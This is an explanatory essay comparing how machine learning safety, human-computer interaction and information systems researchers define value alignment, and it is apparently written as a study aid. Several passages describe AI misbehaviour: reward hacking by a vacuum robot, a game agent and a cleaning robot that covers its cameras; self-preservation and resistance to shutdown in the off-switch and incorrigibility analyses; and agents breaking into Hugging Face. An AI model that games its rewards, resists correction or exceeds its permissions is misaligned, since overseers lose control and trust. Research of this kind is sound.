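# How management, HCI and machine learning researchers defined value alignment

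## Three research communities and one word

Value alignment is agreement between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, or aims at, and what people value. Between about 2015 and 2024, researchers in three academic communities wrote about alignment between computer systems and human values, and each community defined it differently. Researchers in machine learning (ML) safety asked whether a trained system pursues the goal its makers intended. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use computers and how designers should build for them, asked whose values enter a design and how. Some of them had used a method for this, value-sensitive design, since the early 1990s. Researchers in information systems (IS), the business-school discipline that studies how organisations adopt, manage and use information technology, already used the term "strategic alignment"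 for the fit between a firm's technology and its business strategy.

A single product can be aligned in one of these senses but not in another. A hiring program may rank applicants exactly as its developers intended and serve the employer's strategy well, while the rejected applicants, who never used it, have good reason to call it misaligned.

### What each community studies, and where it publishes

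ML researchers build programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They publish mostly at conferences, above all the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A good result is typically a new method that beats earlier ones on a test anyone can run, but it can also be a proof or a clear demonstration of a previously unknown failure. Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist writing on a statistics blog, described the standard alignment procedure in this community. Developers recruit annotators, often with no special experience, who repeatedly choose between a model's outputs under a loose criterion such as "most helpful". A statistical model then turns the choices into a score. The procedure uses people as a source of data, and the questions about them concern measurement: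 how to set up the choice, how much one annotator can reasonably tell, and how to collect the answers efficiently.

HCI researchers also favour conferences. The main one, CHI, began in 1983. The conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW) followed in 1986 and brought in social theory and ethnography, the close observation of people in their own surroundings. According to Jonathan Grudin's *AI and HCI* (2009), a central tenet of the field is that nobody can design a complex interaction from formal rules, so designers have to try interfaces out with people, early and often. A good result is therefore often a finding about people, such as what nurses need from a records system or why users gave up on a prototype. Hullman thought the average HCI researcher could bring this kind of finding to alignment, along with the conviction that different groups want different things from technology.

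Information systems (IS) researchers send their best work to journals such as MIS Quarterly, Information Systems Research and the Journal of Management Information Systems (JMIS). Information Systems Research's *Editorial Statement* describes the journal's mission as knowledge about how anyone from an individual to a nation can use information technology effectively and efficiently for economic and social welfare. Articles should be novel, rigorous and strongly grounded in theory. *Continuing and Extending the MIS Quarterly Trifecta Vision*, by the journal's incoming editor-in-chief, Andrew Burton-Jones (2021), also requires every submission to include a statement of its impact beyond academia, where its readers might be executives, consultants or policymakers. JMIS's *Journal overview* lists machine learning in organisations among its topics, alongside competitive positioning and the business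 value of information technology.

A paper with a better training method and no theory of people or firms could do well at NeurIPS, but Information Systems Research would probably reject it. Twenty careful interviews might be enough for a CHI paper, but an ML reviewer would want to know what the work had improved.

### Instruction, intention, preference, value

Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine should agree with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or values. A machine could satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others. Suppose a woman tells a shopping assistant to order the cheapest coffee. Her *instruction* is the literal request, which the assistant might follow by ordering a single sachet, since nothing costs less. Her *intention* is to get a week's supply of something drinkable at a low price. Her *preference* is how she ranks the options, and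 her past orders suggest that she will pay more for a dark roast. Her *values* are what she considers good or important well beyond this purchase. For example, she believes that farmers deserve a fair wage, though she has never looked into who grows the dark roast.

Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind drew these distinctions for AI researchers in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He also put two more candidates between preference and value: what the woman would want if she were informed and rational (perhaps fair-trade coffee, if she had read the label) and what is objectively good for her (less coffee, if her doctor is right).

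Gabriel looks for faults in each option on the list. Instructions fail when a machine follows them too literally. Intentions can rest on false beliefs or aim at harm. Behaviour is easier to observe, and economists have long studied the preferences that people reveal by choosing, but many different goals could explain any given action. Everyday choices also provide little evidence about what people would want in an emergency. People with little hope of more may stop wanting more, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, and a machine that served only observed preferences would treat their deprivation as what they want. Better information does not solve every problem, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Serving a person's interests can also cause harm, because theft can be in the interest of the thief.

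Gabriel's remaining option is alignment with values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. This lets a designer combine obedience with limits, for example by having the machine follow orders unless they harm others. But engineering cannot determine which values to use or who gets to pick them.

In practice, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers still relied heavily on preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggested they wanted. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers, mainly from January 2019 to January 2024, and found that researchers often used "intention", "preference", "instruction" and "value" interchangeably.

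The word "value" has several meanings even by itself. Gabriel uses it for what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. Batya Friedman and David Hendry, who work on value-sensitive design, define it as "what is important to people in their lives", chiefly in moral matters, a definition quoted in Gabriel and Ghazavi's *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). Their definition seems more descriptive, since a survey can show what is important to people but not what ought to be. The "business value" in JMIS's list of topics is close to the market sense of the word, which Gabriel expressly sets aside.

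### Wiener in 1960, Russell in 2014

The worry predates the definitions. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its maker put in. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Checkers programs that learned from the record of past games were already a counterexample, since they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

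Wiener worried about machines' speed as much as their skill. People might eventually understand a machine's methods, but too late to stop it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener's business version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His military version is a machine that trains on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

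Wiener then writes the sentence that alignment researchers quote, which says that where people cannot intervene in time, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Both Gabriel and Shen et al. quote a shortened version that omits why people cannot intervene, which is that the action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to have the necessary data. The omission matters a little because the short version presents the problem as stating the right goal, which is how ML researchers came to see it. The full passage is also about feedback and about two parties who have communicated their common purpose incompletely, which is closer to what HCI researchers study, while the bottle factory example is a manager's problem.

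Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote about AI in terms of alignment in a 2014 comment on an essay by Jaron Lanier. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on the website Edge, had argued that talk of machines taking over added a layer of religious thinking to a technical field. Russell set aside consciousness and evil intent and considered what happens when a machine becomes very good at making decisions. Its decisions are judged by a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes that a human presumably writes. He warned that this formula may not match the values of the human race, which are hard to pin down, and that a sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it complete its assigned task.

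The comment's central mathematical point concerns an objective that depends on only *k* of a situation's *n* variables, where *k* is smaller than *n*. An optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will change them for even a slight gain in the variables that count. In the coffee order, the objective includes price but not quantity, taste or the growers' wages, which explains the single sachet. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the solution that scores best may be a very bad one.

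Russell's remedy was to change the field's goal from intelligence itself to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". In another essay for Edge, he gave a more immediate reason for the research: domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. Russell has rejected the reading that this means installing one set of values in every machine. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in alignment research believes in a single universal set.

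### Why students of the user had already parted

By 2014, business-school researchers and computer scientists who studied computer users had been working separately for about thirty years. The split began because they studied different users. Information systems (IS) research developed around the expensive machines that companies bought in the 1960s and 1970s, and it focused on the managers who oversaw them and the staff who had to use them. If employees resisted a system, managers had to deal with it. The researchers who gathered at CHI studied people who could choose whether to use a computer, at first programmers and later the owners of personal computers. Grudin calls this discretionary use and treats it as what distinguished CHI from research on people whose jobs required the machine. The two groups' vocabulary still reflects this difference. In 1989 the IS researcher Fred Davis introduced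 a "technology acceptance model" to explain why office workers do or do not use the systems available to them, while CHI authors wrote about "adoption".

Other words had come to mean different things in different research communities before "alignment" did. To an IS researcher, a "user" could be a manager who read printouts and never touched a keyboard, while at CHI a user always used the computer directly. In business schools, "implementation" meant introducing a system into an organisation, but at CHI it meant writing the program. Reviewers who missed these differences rejected papers because of them.

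Career incentives also kept the two groups apart. In the early 2000s, leading IS journals accepted about one submission in ten and IS conferences about six in ten, so IS researchers regarded a conference paper as work in progress. CHI conferences accepted about two in ten, and most authors treated the conference paper as the finished product. CSCW was an attempt to join the two groups. IS researchers at first made up about a third of its programme committee, but by 2002 no member had a main affiliation in IS.

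HCI and AI researchers kept their distance too, though they often shared a department. Grudin, an HCI researcher who had spent years working in AI groups, attributes this to their different goals and their competition for the same funds and students. AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, while HCI researchers wanted to improve products that were about to reach a mass market. HCI languished when AI funding boomed, and it grew during the "AI winters", when sponsors lost patience with AI. At MCC, an American research consortium of the 1980s, some HCI proposals failed because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

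Grudin took part in the history he describes, and he acknowledges that such an account adopts a perspective. Funding and discretion probably do not explain everything. Grudin also predicted that cheap computing would make closer contact between AI and HCI almost inevitable. Fifteen years later, the fields were in contact, but the relationship was still awkward. Hullman saw HCI researchers frustrated that existing work was being reinvented. She also saw little incentive for the average ML researcher to invest in HCI's methods, which were likely to be slow and messy in a field that was moving faster than ever.

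### Porous edges

These communities overlap. Grudin lists people who published in both AI and HCI, including Eric Horvitz, Henry Lieberman and Paul Resnick. Resnick was later one of the leading advisers on the review by Shen and colleagues, whose team came from HCI, ML and several neighbouring fields, but not IS. Gabriel and Ghazavi, whose chapter uses value-sensitive design to think about AI safety, note that value-sensitive design researchers engaged with AI as early as 1992. IS researchers founded an HCI interest group in 2001 and defined its subject by citing CHI authors.

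AI ethics overlaps all three communities. Researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency have shown, for instance, that face-analysis programs tend to perform worse for women and for people who are not white. Gabriel and Ghazavi call such failures "social value misalignment", which makes them a concern of ML safety. HCI researchers are familiar with the question of whom a design leaves out, and the editors of JMIS invite work on how organisational computing can improve equality. It is safer to sort papers by venue than to sort people, since the same author can submit a training method to NeurIPS and an interview study to CHI.

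## Machine learning safety: alignment as a property of the system's objective

Researchers in ML safety usually treat alignment as a property of a system's objective, meaning what the system works to achieve. This view comes from how they build systems. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. A programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. Anything the programmer wanted but left out of the rule has no influence on what the program learns.

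Russell's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. Gabriel describes a similar result in practice. A program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles and scored highly but never finished the race.

Better learning reduces most faults in a learning system, but it doesn't correct a wrong objective. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that maximising the wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Greater capability can even make things worse. A clumsy vacuum robot that never discovers the dumping trick will simply clean the floor, while a better learner may find the trick. With a powerful optimiser, a small mistake in the objective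 may therefore do more harm than a large mistake elsewhere. Together with Russell's neglected variables and Wiener's machines that act too fast for anyone to stop them, this makes a strong case for worrying about the objective first.

The case assumes that a system pursues the objective its makers gave it. That is a fair description of a program that calculates the best action from a written formula, but it is less obviously true of a trained neural network. Researchers in this community developed later definitions partly to address this problem.

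### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Russell's group at Berkeley defined the problem formally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make those actions optimal. They find two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the human's reward the robot's permanent objective. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts efficiently, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

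"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the actions change the state. It also has a reward function that depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human cares about. The human observes θ at the start and the robot does not, but both know the prior probability of each value of θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. Both try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot about θ and the robot benefits from learning, so teaching and learning don't have to be added as separate goals.

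In the paper's worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values *p* paperclips and *q* staples at θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both players take this into account,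 she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to act as teachers, and should not treat their demonstrations as expert performances.

They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned the reward better from demonstrations meant to teach than from expert demonstrations. An HCI researcher would probably notice first that the "human" in this experiment was also a program.

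Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect the definition to long-standing research in economics and management on employees who respond to the wrong incentives, citing Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". An employee has desires of her own, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI system is misaligned only because its makers know something about the goal that it doesn't, and if they could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in.

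### Why an uncertain robot lets people switch it off

A robot with this objective also has a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the robot three options: act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting has a benefit *U* to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off has a benefit of 0. The human knows *U*, so if she is rational, she lets the robot act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the expected benefit of acting at once or switching off.

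For example, suppose the robot gives its plan a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the plan in the bad case.

The result depends on the robot being unsure and the human usually being right. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5.7, but if she is wrong more than about 46% of the time, the robot does better to ignore her. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes she can make before waiting stops being the better choice. A robot that gives the good case a 95% chance should wait only if she is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

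Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programmer's mistake can remove the incentive. If an error led the robot in the example to count the bad case as +1, it would see no outcome in which the human had a reason to stop it, and would learn nothing from her reaching for the switch. This seems only to move the original problem, since the design's safety now depends on specifying the range of possible objectives correctly. Carey would prefer guarantees that depend on something smaller, such as one verified module.

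Later work has made the game more realistic without removing its limits. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to solve larger versions and to drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can learn only so much from watching people when the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose a guest wants either water, which is in the kitchen, or a snack, which is in both the kitchen and the hall. If she walks to the kitchen, a robot that thought the two equally likely can raise its confidence in water only to two thirds, even if it assumes she is perfectly rational.

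### From accidents to motives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which also appeared in June 2016, uses a different vocabulary. It is about accidents, in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. With the wrong objective, the robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover its cameras so that it sees no mess. If the right objective is impractical to check often, it may throw out someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers. Even with a correct objective, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning.

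This is a wider range of failures than the cooperative game covers, but the paper takes the designer's purpose for granted. It supports work on fairness, privacy and economic effects but treats them as separate subjects. It also avoids superintelligence, on the grounds that extreme scenarios make the discussion needlessly speculative.

It is hard to design a reward that keeps a robot from breaking a vase. A robot that loses reward for any change to the room will also resist changes that other people make. Comparing the results of its actions with what would have happened if it had stood still doesn't quite work either, because stopping suddenly while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. A penalty on the robot's power to affect things might lead it to smash the vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

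In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (April 2018), Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, defined alignment by the AI's motive rather than its objective. He called an AI aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still calls it aligned because it is trying to do what H wants. Under this definition, better information about H's preferences would make the AI a better assistant but wouldn't make it more aligned.

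Christiano chose such a narrow definition because the problems it leaves out seemed less urgent and seemed likely to need different techniques. Under this definition, an aligned system can still do a great deal of damage. If a system has a completely wrong idea of what its user wants and pursues it competently, it is hard to say whether the system has made an honest mistake or has a different goal. Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise", and that "what H wants" is even less clear than "trying".

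The post also warns against assuming that a system's motive is the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to maximise it. If the same is true of trained systems, a correct objective does not guarantee an aligned system, so the strong case for putting the objective first covers only part of the problem.

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) found no single accepted definition of alignment at the end of 2018, though Christiano's had gained "a decent amount of traction". By 2021 Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment", for example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

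In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues brought behaviour back into the definition. They wanted agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", so buying apples for someone who wanted oranges would now be a failure. They proposed separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. A reward model learns the user's intentions from feedback, and an agent then learns by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, since most humans manage to learn each other's, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

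Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences the agent should follow, how to combine those of different users, and when the agent should disobey. They deal with one agent and one user, and say their method will work with any ethical framework if the feedback is sufficient. Gabriel doubts that the method is so independent of the choice of ethical framework. RL maximises total reward over time, which suits utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It is harder to see how RL would guarantee respect for rights, which rule out some actions whatever the total.

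### Turning comparisons into a reward

The best-known way of training a reward model is slightly older. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed a person two short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. With language models, the person compares two written answers.

The data contain only choices, while RL needs numbers. Researchers therefore assume that each answer has a hidden score, *r*, and that the scores determine how often people choose one answer over another:

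P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

Here exp(x) means *e* to the power x, where *e* is about 2.718. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If answer a scores 3 and answer b scores 2, the gap is 1 and the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same result, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

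Training works backwards from people's choices to the scores. If 73 people out of 100 prefer a, the gap in scores that makes their choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Most pairs in a real dataset appear only once or a few times, so a neural network computes the scores from the answers, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. But the formula loses information, because the gap is about 1 whether everyone slightly prefers a or 73 people strongly prefer it and 27 can't stand it.

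In the last step, the language model trains against the reward model. Its objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

average of r(answer) − β × drift

The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. Suppose the starting model gives answers *a* and *b* equally often, and the reward model scores *a* 1 point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives *a* about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives *a* more than 99.99% of the time, even if the reward model's score for *a* is wrong.

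The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. Without it, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a language model may exploit those mistakes and produce nonsense that scores well. The vacuum robot had the same problem, except that here the flawed objective comes from data.

OpenAI used this procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) cite Leike and colleagues in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and say that they want models to act in accordance with the user's intention. The model first learned from example answers and then trained against a reward model, as above. Labellers judged its answers more appropriate after this training. But the reward model predicted which answer OpenAI's labellers would prefer, and the labellers were not the users whose intention the definition refers to.

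### Helpful, honest and harmless

A definition that mentions only the user's intentions is harder to defend for a general-purpose assistant, since a user may intend to build a bomb. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these three words because they are simple and memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. They also thought a broad definition would make alignment easier to measure, because it encourages testers to pose all kinds of challenges. The three words have been associated with Anthropic, the company where they worked, ever since.

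The "harmless" criterion brings people other than the user into the definition. The criteria can then conflict, as when a user asks for help building a bomb, and Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no AI can be maximally aligned with two different people. Whoever deploys a system has to take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it.

In an appendix, Askell and colleagues define alignment more abstractly as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes the same way. They then list questions this leaves open, including whether the rankings should reflect preferences, wellbeing or ethics, which people count, and exactly what "overlap" between rankings means. They also considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them.

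Anthropic soon trained assistants on human comparisons too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) call the three criteria a pragmatic definition and worry that their techniques may align models only "on the surface".

### Six targets

Gabriel's six possible targets of alignment show how much these definitions differ, although the fit is loose.

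| Target | Main difficulty | Closest ML definition |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Literal readings, as in the boat race | A reward function written by hand |
| Expressed intentions | The user may be misinformed or mean harm | Leike and colleagues |
| Revealed preferences | Many goals explain the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| Informed preferences | Nobody can observe them directly, and informed people can still mean harm | None of those above |
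| Interests | What benefits one person may wrong another | Askell and colleagues, on helpfulness |
| Values | Someone has to decide which values | Askell and colleagues, on all three criteria together |

In principle, θ could stand for anything a person values, but learning θ from her actions brings the cooperative game close to revealed preferences. Christiano's definition could go in several rows, depending on what "wants" means.

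Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to get values into a machine, and a normative part, which values to choose. Learning from people does not avoid the normative part, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel and Ghazavi add that alignment research has tended to consider a single operator, which hides the question of what to do when people disagree.

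*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about choices they have made and what they were looking for when they made them.

### Are preferences the right target?

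The most thorough criticism of preferences as the target comes from AI researchers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a "preferentist" approach with four claims: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences; rational agents maximise expected utility; a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible; and it is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences. Most alignment methods assume at least two of these claims, and the paper's examples include the cooperative game and the comparison formula. Six years earlier, Carroll had surveyed alignment approaches and treated each one as a version of the cooperative game.

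Their central argument is that a preference only ranks two options, without including the reason for the ranking. Two labellers might choose the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is funny. The dataset records the same choice twice, but the labellers may well disagree about the next pair. Honesty and humour are values, meaning concepts that both describe something and judge it, and people use these values to construct their preferences when they need to choose.

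People sometimes can't say which of two options they prefer. One of the paper's examples is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding a small sum of money to one option would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. The comparison formula can't represent this, because it always assigns a gap between two options, and a gap of 0 means that each is equally likely to be chosen. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment did, however, let people answer that they were unable to compare two clips.

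Preferences also change over time and depend on other people, and a theory of how to satisfy them doesn't establish which ones are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and would have the people it affects negotiate those standards. This differs greatly from aligning a system with "what H wants", and may be familiar to HCI researchers.

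Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept that reward models work well enough where people actually use them. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can capture the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to extending the same method to a general assistant that helps someone for years.

I think the difficulty of replacing preferences is more than a small point in their favour, since a laboratory can collect a million comparisons and nobody has a comparable supply of negotiated standards. A better reply, though, is that comparisons are a method and need not be the target. A labeller can judge which of two answers is more honest, or which better fits the role of a tutor, whatever she personally prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept this, because one of their interim suggestions is to train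 a separate reward model for each value and weight the models according to the context. That leaves the emigrant's problem, because someone still has to choose the weights.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds to the criticism by arguing that people form their preferences partly through interacting with AI, so a system can satisfy those preferences by changing them. In the coffee example, an assistant that talks the woman into liking the cheapest coffee would satisfy her preferences as well as one that finds the dark roast she enjoys. The preferentist approach nevertheless remains the dominant technical paradigm, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026).

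### OpenAI's current definitions

OpenAI's recent documents no longer define alignment by a single target. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes misalignment as behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". This covers most of Gabriel's list, but the "or" leaves open which takes priority when they conflict.

Under the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, models should follow a chain of command that includes the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

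Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Goal alignment, which is close to Christiano's definition, is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been set. Value alignment is whether it holds to high-level principles when its objectives are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment includes honesty, integrity and "love for humanity", and this is what Pachocki usually means by alignment when discussing its long-term importance.

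Pachocki sees the fundamental difficulty as generalisation, or whether what a model learned in training carries over to new situations. One current method rewards a model for behaviour that fits a written specification or a preference model, but it can fail in situations the training didn't cover. Pachocki's example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had been taught. The other method relies on examples of good conduct in the data a model first learns from. Enough later training on very hard tasks can undo the effect of these examples, as the model learns to adapt its apparently aligned reasoning to whatever achieves the goal.

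Both failures can happen even if the developers wrote down exactly what they wanted, so a definition based only on the stated objective would not cover them. OpenAI's two positions are also not easy to combine. Pachocki wants models that keep human values even when they believe they are unsupervised, while under the Model Spec they should leave the good of humanity to the company and follow the chain of command.

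## Value-sensitive design: alignment as a way of designing

ML researchers define alignment as a property of a finished system, such as its objective, motive or pattern of behaviour. Researchers in value-sensitive design focus on how the system is designed. They want designers to work out the relevant values with the people it will affect, both before and during building, and to let those values shape the design. Most of them argued for this without using the word "alignment".

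The case for this view is that many decisions besides the objective go into a system. Someone at the company that made the hiring program decided which past employees counted as successes, how many names a recruiter would see, whether rejected applicants would get a reason, and whether a recruiter could overrule the ranking. Each decision can help some people and harm others, and even a model that learned its objective perfectly would put all of them into effect.

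Early decisions can also limit which values anyone can consider later. Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of UrbanSim in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the 2006 chapter that first set out the whole method. UrbanSim forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more. A coarse map is enough to simulate car traffic, but residents who care about walkable neighbourhoods need a finer one. If the programmers had built only the coarse map, the city could not later have used UrbanSim to study walking. Russell warned about leaving variables out of the objective, but in this case the variable would have been left out of the simulated city.

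People often discover what matters to them only when they see a system working, so asking everyone for a list of values at the start is not enough. This is the reason to involve them while designers are building the system as well as before.

Friedman defines a value as what is important to people. This definition covers morning tea as well as friendship and clean air, but value-sensitive design focuses on moral values such as privacy and fairness.

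### Three kinds of investigation

The method combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers move back and forth between them, and a finding in one can change the others. An early example is a project by Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer.

In a *conceptual* investigation, designers ask whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The value here was informed consent. Drawing on the rules for research on human subjects, the team settled on five criteria: the website must disclose the likely benefits and harms, the user must understand them, nobody may force her to agree, she must be mentally capable of deciding, and she must have a clear chance to refuse, including later on.

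In a *technical* investigation, the kind that published projects are most likely to skip, designers study the technology itself. The team first checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against the criteria. By 1999 both browsers gave users more control over cookies than in 1995, but neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Both still accepted every cookie by default, which treated new users as having agreed to cookies they hadn't been told about.

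Technical investigations can also involve building something. The team modified the Mozilla browser to show a coloured entry in a sidebar whenever a site set a cookie. Entries for third-party cookies were red and the rest were green, and clicking an entry opened the controls for that cookie.

In *empirical* investigations, researchers study people, using anything from interviews to heart-rate monitors. Trials of the new browser led the team to add minimal distraction, a criterion it had not found in its reading. If a browser asks for consent too often, people stop paying attention and accept or refuse by rote, as many do with cookie banners. A program rewarded for the number of consents it collected would count the rote acceptances as successes.

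### People who never use the system

Friedman and colleagues divide the people a system affects into *direct stakeholders*, who use the system or its output, and *indirect stakeholders*, who don't but are still affected by its use. Designers of computerised medical records, for instance, have often thought carefully about doctors, nurses and insurers but too little about patients, who are indirect stakeholders.

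In another project, researchers put a large screen in an office and showed a live view of the plaza outside, to test whether it calmed people as a real window does. Early results suggested that people looked at the screen as often as at a window, though long looks at the real view relieved more stress. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, since they did not know they were appearing on an office wall. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to one viewer or to millions.

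The conflict between the office worker's wellbeing and the passer-by's privacy is a *value tension*. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such conflicts as constraints on the design and to look for an option that satisfies both sides before concluding that one value must be given up. For example, some office video systems blur the picture so that colleagues can tell whether someone is in without seeing what she is doing.

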